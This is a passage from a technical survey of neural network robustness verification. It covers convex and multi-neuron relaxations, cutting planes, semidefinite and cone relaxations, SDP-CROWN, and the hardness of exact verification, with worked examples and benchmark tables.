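If each zᵢ varies freely within its pre-activation bounds, the first two brackets on the right have a minimum of −1 each and the third has a minimum of 0, which gives −0.5 again. Each bracket is a weighted sum of one neuron's input and output, so its minimum over the ReLU's graph occurs at (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), the corners of the triangle. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore leaves every minimum unchanged. The argument applies only when each activation has its own inputs, as with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows.

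### What the best linear program could certify

To test whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for trained networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using 22 years of total compute time.

The table gives their results on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within the radius. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound. The exact search represents the on/off state of each unstable neuron as a 0-or-1 variable and was limited to an hour per problem.

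| Network and training | Ordinary error | Attack found | Exact search | Best linear program | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100, trained on attacks | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| One layer of 500, trained on attacks | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Two layers of 100, trained on the relaxation | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

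In the first row, the exact search proved at least 65.63% of the images robust, while the best linear program certified only 38.41%. So more than a quarter of the test images are provably robust, but no neuron-by-neuron relaxation can certify them. Solving the linear program exactly, instead of using the fast method, raised the certified share by less than ten percentage points.

The network in the last row was trained to make Wong and Kolter's bound as good as possible, and the linear program came within three points of the exact answer for that network. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for networks trained without a relaxation in mind.

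These figures are from 2019. The range for the exact search is wide because of the solvers and time limit used then, and today's tools would probably narrow it. The linear programming column reports an optimum, so faster computers would reach 61.59% sooner but would not lower it.

### A constraint on two neurons at once

In the example network, the triangles for h₁ and h₂ add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. On the square, a stronger inequality holds:

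h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

There are three cases to check. If both neurons are on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ ≤ 1. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + |x₂|, and |x₂| ≤ 1. If both are off, the sum is 0, and x₁ ≥ −1. The margin then satisfies

m = 1.5 + h₃ − (h₁ + h₂) ≥ 0.5 + h₃ − x₁ ≥ 0.5,

where the last step uses h₃ ≥ x₁ from the third neuron's triangle. The bound is now exact.

The joint inequality is tighter because the two inputs, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, cannot take every combination of values in their ranges. Each ranges over [−2, 2], but the pair only fills the diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). In these variables the inequality reads h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1, and both sides are equal at all four corners. It would be false at z₁ = z₂ = 2, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3, but no input in the square produces that pair. If the pair could reach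 every point in the box, treating the neurons together would gain nothing, because the tightest convex set for the pair would be given by applying each neuron's triangle relaxation separately.

### Groups of neurons: k-ReLU and PRIMA

A verifier can find such constraints automatically. It picks a small group of neurons and bounds sums and differences of their inputs as well as the inputs themselves. In the example, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ both range over [−2, 2], which describes the diamond exactly. The verifier then splits this region by which neurons are on. The neurons' outputs are linear on each part, so the convex hull of all the parts gives the joint inequalities, which the verifier adds to the linear program alongside the triangle constraints.

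The first method of this kind, k-ReLU, treats up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, and the computation needed for exact convex hulls grows quickly with the dimension. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) replaced exact hulls with approximate ones and extended the idea to any non-linear activation. It certified more images than earlier methods, by up to 14% on ReLU networks, 30% on sigmoid networks and 34% on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

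### Cuts for one neuron and all its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) tightens the relaxation while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle describes a neuron's output as a function of the single number z = w·x + b, whereas the paper's relaxation describes it as a function of the whole vector x of previous-layer outputs, over a box.

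The lower bounds stay the same, but there are now many upper ones. Suppose that all weights are positive (an input with a negative weight can be flipped), and that input i lies in [Lᵢ, Uᵢ]. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their lowest and the others at their highest. Whenever ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and adding one more input j to I would make it negative,

ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ (sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) over i in I) + ℓ(I)(xⱼ − Lⱼ)/(Uⱼ − Lⱼ).

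Together with the lower bounds and the box, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly. For the first neuron of the example network, they are h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. The triangle's upper bound, h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, is their average. At the corner (1, −1), the triangle allows h₁ = 1, but the second inequality limits h₁ to its true value, 0.

The improvement over the triangle relaxation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of inequalities can grow faster, to as many as about 5 × 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. A verifier therefore adds inequalities only as needed. It solves the relaxed problem, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. An inequality added this way is called a cutting plane, or cut. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of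 inputs.

They built two verifiers. OptC2V adds cuts to a linear program in three rounds. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines, finds the point where the resulting bound is lowest, and replaces a neuron's upper line with a cut if that point violates the cut. They ran both on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, minus the misclassified ones, using networks trained without adversarial training. In the table, 6 × 100 means six layers of 100 neurons, and the ℓ∞ radii are 0.026 and 0.015.

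| Method | 6 × 100: images certified | Seconds per image | 9 × 200: images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |
| kPoly, based on k-ReLU | 441 | not comparable | 506 | not comparable |
| Survived attack | 842 | | 911 | |

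FastC2V certified more images than the linear program in a fraction of the time, so one well-chosen line per neuron can certify more than the best possible use of the triangles. On a larger network trained for certification, however, the linear program did better, certifying 743 images to FastC2V's 691. Hundreds of images survived the attack, but no method certified them.

In the example network, these cuts for the second neuron are h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. At the origin, the cuts still allow h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, so the bound stays at −0.5. The value h₁ = 1 is an average over the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and h₂ = 1 is an average over (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each value is possible alone, but no single mixture of inputs that averages to the origin gives both. Only a constraint on h₁ and h₂ together can rule out this combination.

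Standard linear programming packages are slow with these cuts. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) solves the dual problem instead, where nearly all the dual variables can stay at zero. One of its solvers keeps a small, growing set of non-zero dual variables. The other's memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Running on a GPU, both gave better bounds than an off-the-shelf solver in about a tenth of the time. De Palma and colleagues also warn that the cuts use only the box bounds on x, so if a verifier drops the separate pre-activation bounds on z, the relaxation with cuts can be looser than the triangle.

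### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

Backward substitution can use joint constraints without a linear programming solver. GCP-CROWN, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds the multiplied cut to the margin before substituting.

For the joint constraint of the example network, the quantity h₁ + h₂ − x₁ − 1 is never positive, so

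m ≥ m + β(h₁ + h₂ − x₁ − 1) for every β ≥ 0.

Substituting the usual lines on the right, with a slope of 1 for h₃, gives the bound −0.5 + β for β between 0 and 1. The bound rises from its old value of −0.5 at β = 0 to the exact value of 0.5 at β = 1, then falls again. Every β gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can tune β together with the slopes.

A cut in GCP-CROWN may involve neurons from any layers, and also the on/off states. Let s be 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Then

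h ≤ us and h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

describe the upper side of the ReLU exactly. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives the triangle's upper line. Keeping s makes other cuts available, because it has to be a whole number. For example, if the constraints imply s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.5 for two neurons, then at most one of them can be on, and s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 is a valid cut. Solvers for problems with whole-number variables have relied on such rounding arguments for decades.

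Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from one of these solvers, which they ran on the CPU with its search through cases switched off while bound propagation ran on the GPU. The solver could rarely verify a large network itself, but it quickly produced useful cuts. The combination was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, in less than five seconds on average, and it verified twice as many instances of the harder oval21 benchmark as the winner of the 2021 verification contest. GCP-CROWN became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2022.

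Chiu and colleagues note that cuts usually help less as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and each triangle gets larger.

### Joint constraints for a few neurons only

Generating joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time. They score each neuron by how much the output bounds would tighten if its state were known, and choose the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. The constraints bound sums and differences of the neurons' outputs, with each output adjusted by a multiple of that neuron's input. For d neurons there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 sign patterns, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

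For each pattern, the method finds a limit for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest one, so the constraint holds in all of them. Shmuel and Katz added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, allowing up to 235 minutes per question.

| Bounds computed at the start | Questions settled, of 344 | Average seconds per settled question |
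|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

The averages cover different sets of questions, so they understate the difference between fast and slow methods. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy questions. The full version was best on one network, which ends in a softmax. It settled all 36 questions there, against 29 for the partial version and 10 for DeepPoly. The comparison shows that a few well-placed joint constraints improve Marabou on small networks. It includes no GPU-based verifier, so it doesn't show how the method would rank against α,β-CROWN.

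### Why no single-neuron relaxation is exact for max

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, the source of the earlier result on one-variable functions and IBP, also proves that no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂). In a single-neuron relaxation, each constraint involves only one neuron's input z and its output.

A network can compute the maximum of two inputs with one ReLU, as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. The upper bound on the output is then ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because the network has only one unstable neuron and so there is nothing to group. The cuts of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues include ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to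 the true maximum of 1.

The theorem applies only when the bounds must be exact on every box of inputs. On the unit square alone, even interval bounds are exact for the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)), which also computes the maximum there. When both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the triangle relaxation gives that network an upper bound of 0.75, but the true maximum is 0.5.

### Even the best layer-by-layer relaxation is incomplete

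With enough neurons in a group, joint constraints are exact for any network with one hidden layer, as they were for the example network, because the margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. In their work on multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for deeper networks, even if the verifier computes the exact convex hull of all the neurons in a layer together.

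Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1:

v₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

f = |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|

A second layer of four ReLUs computes the absolute values. The true minimum of f is 1. If either neuron is off, its term is |0 − 1| = 1, so f ≥ 1. If both are on, v₁ + v₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f ≥ 2 − (v₁ + v₂) ≥ 1.

The input (−1, −1) produces the pair (v₁, v₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). The convex hull of all such pairs therefore contains the midpoint of these two, (1, 1), where f = 0. No input produces (1, 1), but a relaxation that treats one layer at a time has to allow it. Constraints on the second layer can't remove it, because they must hold for every pair that the first layer's constraints allow. The relaxed bound is therefore at most 0, and multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily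 large.

Constraints that span several layers would handle this case, but Mao and colleagues show that they also fail if the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth, even 99%. One can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two halves of the counterexample, until no constraint reaches from one half to the other. A verifier could delete these artificial layers before it starts, but the theorem still holds as a statement about all networks, and it extends to sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues formalized their proofs in Lean. GCP-CROWN's cuts can span the whole network, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but finding enough cuts to make every bound exact is as hard as the original problem.

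One way to make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact again is to rewrite the network. In the counterexample, 1 + ReLU(f − 1) equals f at every input, because f is never below 1, and its relaxed lower bound is 1. More generally, Mao and colleagues append a few neurons that clip the output to its true range. This doesn't work as an algorithm because it requires knowing that range in advance. They conclude that, for any given input set, every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that joint relaxations bound exactly, and they contrast this with the theorem about max. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because clipping to a known range also makes plain intervals exact on one fixed set. Stronger evidence for joint relaxations is that they bound the max network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) exactly on every box.

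The other way is to cut the input set into convex pieces whose images remain convex after each layer, so that taking the convex hull adds no points. For the lower bound in the counterexample, three pieces are enough: the inputs where the first neuron is off, those where the second is off, and those where both are on. On each of the first two, one of the terms is exactly 1. On the third, v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1, and the relaxation again gives 1.

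Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. Their count assumes that a verifier must find the exact minimum on each piece, and that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until no neuron is unstable. A verifier that needs only a positive margin can stop much earlier. Bounding each piece jointly also takes more computation, so Shmuel and Katz computed their constraints once, before any splitting, and went back to DeepPoly for the pieces.

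## Semidefinite relaxations and Euclidean perturbations

The joint constraints of the previous section cover chosen groups of neurons, while a semidefinite relaxation relates all the neurons at once through the products of their values. It certifies the example network on the square of radius 1, where the triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.5. It also suits ℓ2 balls, which linear bound propagation handles badly.

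### From ReLU to a matrix of products

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of a neuron. The output h equals ReLU(z) if and only if

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0.

The equation h(h − z) = 0 makes h either 0 or z, and the inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. The input bounds l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. These constraints only restate the verification problem, which is still non-convex because of the equation for h.

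The next step, called the lift, collects the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs of the example network in a vector v = (1, x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, h₃) and forms the 6 × 6 matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the products vᵢvⱼ. The first row of P contains the values themselves, so each quadratic constraint is linear in the entries of P. For the first neuron, h₁(h₁ − z₁) = 0 becomes h₁² = h₁x₁ + h₁x₂, which relates three entries of P.

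The verifier now treats the entries as variables, so it needs a condition that relates them. A matrix has the form vvᵀ if and only if it is positive semidefinite and has rank at most one. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w, which holds for vvᵀ because wᵀvvᵀw = (w·v)². The relaxation drops the rank condition because it is not convex. This leaves a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of the entries subject to linear constraints and one positive semidefinite condition. The matrix of every actual input satisfies these constraints, so the optimum is a lower bound on the margin.

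### What the matrix records

The triangles have no variables for products, so they cannot express how the sizes of two neurons' inputs are related. In the example network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and their squares satisfy

z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4

on the square of radius 1. For any ReLU, the quantity y = 2h − z is the absolute value of z, and h(h − z) = 0 gives y² = z². Hence y₁² + y₂² ≤ 4, which limits y₁ + y₂ to 2√2, and

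h₁ + h₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂) + ½(y₁ + y₂) ≤ x₁ + √2.

The triangles allow x₁ + 2. With h₃ ≥ x₁, the margin is at least 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086. The argument uses only linear relations between entries of P and the nonnegativity of squares, which positive semidefiniteness guarantees, so the bound holds for every matrix in the relaxation. The bound is also the relaxation's optimum, because one of the matrices has h₁ = h₂ = √2/2 and x₁ = x₂ = h₃ = 0.

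On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the input constraint is x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The same steps give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and an exact lower bound of 0.5 on the margin. The proof for the square used only x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, so its bound holds on the whole disc through the square's corners.

For a single neuron the triangle is the tighter relaxation, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out. If z lies between −1 and 3, the triangle limits h to 0.75 at z = 0, while the matrix constraints allow √3/2, or about 0.87. The semidefinite program can do better when many neurons share inputs. They proved this for one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, random weights of ±1 and the sum of the outputs as the objective. At the origin the triangles let every neuron output d/2, so the linear program gives a bound of at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite program gives at most a constant times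 m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the two bounds grows like √d.

They also tested trained MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method left uncertified and the share that an attack made the network misclassify.

| Training method | Hidden layers | Attack succeeded | Semidefinite program | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 500 | 15% | 20% | 97% |
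| Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation | 500 | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Attacks | 200, 100, 50 | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The semidefinite program did better even on the network trained for the linear one. The last row exaggerates the difference, because both programs took their hidden-layer ranges from interval arithmetic, and tighter pre-activation bounds would have helped the linear program. The semidefinite program also needed those ranges, which it used in constraints that link each hidden value to its square. Without these constraints, it left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

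### The cost of a full matrix

For a network with N inputs and neurons in total, P has about N² entries. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers, factorise matrices of this size at every iteration, which takes on the order of N³ operations. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. With 65,000 neurons, P would have more than 4 billion entries and take up about 34 gigabytes. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 neurons, even for specialised solvers on accelerators.

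Solving the semidefinite program only where faster bounds fail can save time. *Cascading Robustness Verification* first tries a linear program on each image and moves to the semidefinite program if that fails. In one MNIST test, this cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%. The accuracy rose because the semidefinite solver, used alone, failed to converge on some images.

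### When the relaxation is exact

If the program's optimal matrix is unique and has rank one, it corresponds to an actual input, and the bound is the true minimum. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this happens for the related problem of finding the smallest input change that brings the last hidden layer within a distance r of a chosen target. For a single neuron with a target output of 1 and a starting input of −1, the relaxation is exact unless r lies between 0.5 and 1. For one hidden layer, Zhang gives conditions on the weights, the target and r that guarantee exactness.

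Extra layers usually make the relaxation loose. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), but lifting it as two layers adds a second relaxed neuron and loosens the constraint on the first. Zhang's solver found rank-one solutions for the first layer of a convolutional MNIST network in up to 100% of cases, but in none once the network had two or more layers. The ordinary margin problem is the limit of Zhang's problem as r grows, where the relaxation is generally loose. Even one hidden layer does not guarantee tightness, since the example network's bound on the square is 0.086 and the true minimum is 0.5.

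A stricter condition on the matrix can close more of the gap. Let n = h − z, the part of the input that the ReLU removes. Both h and n are non-negative for every neuron, so the product of any two of these quantities is also non-negative. The matrix that gives 0.086 violates this condition, because its entries make h₁(h₃ − x₁) equal to −½. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, study the relaxation that requires all such entries to be non-negative. It requires the least computation in a family of relaxations that approaches an exact but intractable formulation, in which P must equal BBᵀ for some B with no negative entries. On 100 small ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

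One method avoids the full matrix by writing it as a product of two thin matrices with two columns each. In tests, its solving time grew linearly with network size. However, the smaller problem is non-convex, so the solver can stop at a local minimum, and the value it finds can't be used as a proof until a separate calculation confirms that it is the global minimum.

### Second-order cone relaxations

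Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep the triangles and add variables for a few selected products. Their method scores pairs of values by how much they are likely to affect the margin and keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer. McCormick envelopes bound each product. In place of one condition on the whole matrix, the method requires

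(ab)² ≤ a² · b²

for each selected pair, with the product and the two squares as separate variables. This is positive semidefiniteness for a 2 × 2 block, and solvers handle it as a second-order cone constraint, which takes far less work than a condition on a large matrix. The ReLU equation ties h² to the selected products, and an interval covers the products left out.

They compared the relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

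| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cones | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| All three in sequence | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Survived attack | 90.00% | |

The sequence in the fourth row handles each rival class separately. It applies a more computationally intensive method only to the classes that remain unresolved, and stops processing an image as soon as the semidefinite program fails for one class. The time shown also reflects a shortcut that adds the semidefinite constraints in stages.

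On convolutional networks trained for certification, the share of images certified by the cone relaxation ranged from 0.33 percentage points below α,β-CROWN's to 2.67 points above it. The tests used 300 MNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images, so the largest difference is eight images. The cone relaxation took about as long as α,β-CROWN on MNIST and two and a half times as long on CIFAR-10. On two MNIST networks tested at a radius larger than the training radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte GPU. The cone relaxation finished but certified only about 8% of the images, while about a third survived attack. The evidence supports the cone relaxation more as a low-compute middle step between linear and semidefinite programs than as a replacement for α,β-CROWN. All the tests used ℓ∞ perturbations.

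Constraints on pairs are also weaker than requiring the full matrix to be positive semidefinite. On the example network's square, they leave the bound at −0.5 even when every product is included. At the origin, they allow h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, with the entries of P for x₁², x₂² and h₁² equal to 1 and those for h₁x₁ and h₁x₂ equal to ½. Every pair satisfies its inequality, but the block of P for 1, x₁ and h₁ has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, ½) and (1, ½, 1), and its determinant is −¼. Such a block of a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so the full relaxation excludes this point.

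### Why boxes are loose for ℓ2 balls

The linear bounds used in linear bound propagation must hold over a whole box. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball are √n times the ball's radius from the ball's centre. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network ConvLarge has 32,768 neurons, so √n is about 181.

Consider the sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs z₁, …, z₁₀₀ range over the unit ℓ2 ball. The largest possible value is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input on its own ranges over [−1, 1], so its upper line is ½z + ½. Adding the lines gives

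sum of ReLU(zᵢ) ≤ ½(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀) + 50.

The dual norm formula limits the sum of the inputs to 10 on the ball, so the bound is 5 from the slopes plus 50 from the constant, or 55. Nearly all of the excess comes from the constant, which allows every neuron to be at its loosest point at once.

### The SDP-CROWN bound

SDP-CROWN, by Chiu and colleagues, keeps the slopes of linear bound propagation and replaces the constant. For inputs z in the ball ‖z‖₂ ≤ ρ, any coefficients c and any slopes g,

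c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ρ‖φ‖₂, where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive this from a semidefinite relaxation, but it also has a short direct proof. Coordinate i contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ)|zᵢ| to c·ReLU(z) − g·z if zᵢ is positive, and gᵢ|zᵢ| if zᵢ is negative. Both are at least φᵢ|zᵢ|, so by Hölder's inequality the sum is at least −ρ‖φ‖₂. Some point of the ball attains this value, so no larger constant is valid for the same slopes.

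Bounding the sum of the 100 ReLUs from above is the same as bounding its negative from below, so every cᵢ is −1 and every gᵢ is −½. Then every φᵢ is also −½, and ‖φ‖₂ = ½√100 = 5. The constant falls from 50 to 5, a factor of √n, and the bound becomes 5 + 5 = 10, which is the true maximum.

If the ball has a centre ẑ other than the origin, the constant becomes

−½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

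Here λ is the dual variable for the constraint that z lies in the ball, and by weak duality every positive λ gives a sound bound. Gradient ascent optimizes λ together with the slopes α. The method adds one scalar per layer to α-CROWN, whereas a full semidefinite program adds a matrix.

Each layer needs a ball that contains its neurons' inputs. Chiu and colleagues multiply the input radius by the spectral norm of every weight matrix up to that layer, which is the most the matrix can stretch a Euclidean length. The ReLUs in between never increase distances. (The paper's formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs. The ball must be centred on the values that the network actually computes for the original input.)

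The first-layer weight matrix of the example network has spectral norm √3. On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, slopes of −½, −½ and 1 for the three neurons cancel every x term and leave a constant of −√3·√½, or about −1.225. The resulting margin bound is 0.275, which is tighter than the 0.086 from linear bound propagation but looser than the 0.5 from the full semidefinite program.

### Experiments with ℓ2 perturbations

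The largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons. They used the first 200 test images and a small ℓ2 radius of 8/255, which allows a change of eight steps on the eight-bit scale in one value, or of one step in each of 64 values. The network classified 74% of the images correctly without an attack and 72.5% under attack. α-CROWN verified only 2.5%, in 47 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which also splits neurons into cases, verified 5.0% in 289 seconds per image, and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% in 73 seconds per image.

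A much simpler method also outperformed bound propagation. It multiplies the spectral norms of the layers to bound how far the margin can fall within the ball. It verified 47.5% of the images and took about a second to compute for the whole network. The table also gives verified accuracy for some of the other networks.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Survived attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of layer norms | SDP-CROWN |
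|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

The first row, a network of 994 neurons, is an exception. There β-CROWN beat SDP-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN, which uses cutting planes, verified 41% of images. A full semidefinite solver verified 53%, almost all the images that survived attack, but took about 0.3 hours per image. The full relaxation can therefore be much tighter than SDP-CROWN where it is practical to run.

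The training also favoured SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues retrained every network with a penalty on its spectral norms, which keeps the balls small in the deeper layers. The penalty also improves the bound from the product of layer norms. The results show that bound propagation fails to certify most of the robustness of such networks under ℓ2 perturbations, but they don't show that SDP-CROWN works on networks trained in the usual way.

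### Networks without small spectral norms

In November 2026 Chiu and colleagues reported that SDP-CROWN can weaken considerably on networks trained without such a penalty, and explained why. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted and wider in some directions than others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball, or in an ellipsoid whose axes follow the coordinates. In the narrowest direction, the enclosure can be too wide by a factor equal to the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value, after rescaling. The example network is an extreme case because its three neuron inputs depend on only two numbers. The inputs fill a flat ellipse with half-widths of √3 and √2, but the ball around it has a radius of √3 in all three dimensions, so SDP-CROWN's bound was 0.275 instead of 0.5.

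The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape by describing each layer's inputs as Wx + b, where x lies in the set already found for the previous layer. This description is exact for the first layer when the input set is an ℓ2 ball. The method also optimises the slopes for the tilted shape, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from linear bounds computed for the box and adjusts only the constant.

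The more detailed shape again requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. The method replaces this requirement with scaled diagonal dominance, a stricter condition that is easier to check. After a suitable rescaling of the rows and columns, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix that meets this condition is positive semidefinite, so the bound remains sound, though it may be looser than under the original condition. For convolutional layers, a GPU can evaluate the terms without storing the full matrix.

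On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without the penalty, verified accuracy was 17–57.5% higher than with the best earlier methods. The improvement rose to 27–63.5% when Chiu and colleagues combined the new bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

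## Splitting the problem until the answer is exact

Every relaxation described so far leaves a gap on some networks. A verifier can close the gap by dividing the perturbation set into pieces and bounding the margin on each one. A neuron's relaxation gets tighter as the range of its input narrows, and it becomes exact once the neuron is stable. With enough pieces the answer is exact, but the number of pieces can double with every unstable neuron.

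### Why exact verification is hard

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or to show that none exist. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each with three different variables, and at least one of the three entries in every clause must hold. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows polynomially with the formula's length.

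A ReLU network can encode any such formula, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast SAT solver. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and two groups of neurons:

- One neuron per clause outputs 1 if the true-or-false values violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. For the clause above, it is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).
- Two neurons per variable compute t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

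The margin is the sum of all the clause neurons and all the distances, minus ½. If some assignment satisfies the formula, every term is zero there and the margin is −½. If none does, the margin is at least ½ everywhere, because rounding each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. At the original input, each of that clause's three entries equals its variable's distance t, so the clause's neuron outputs at least 1 minus the three distances. The sum adds those distances back, so it is at least 1.

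The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution. Ladner and colleagues describe a contest benchmark built on a similar encoding, also with one neuron per clause and two per variable. It contains 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all 100, so not every instance is hard, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

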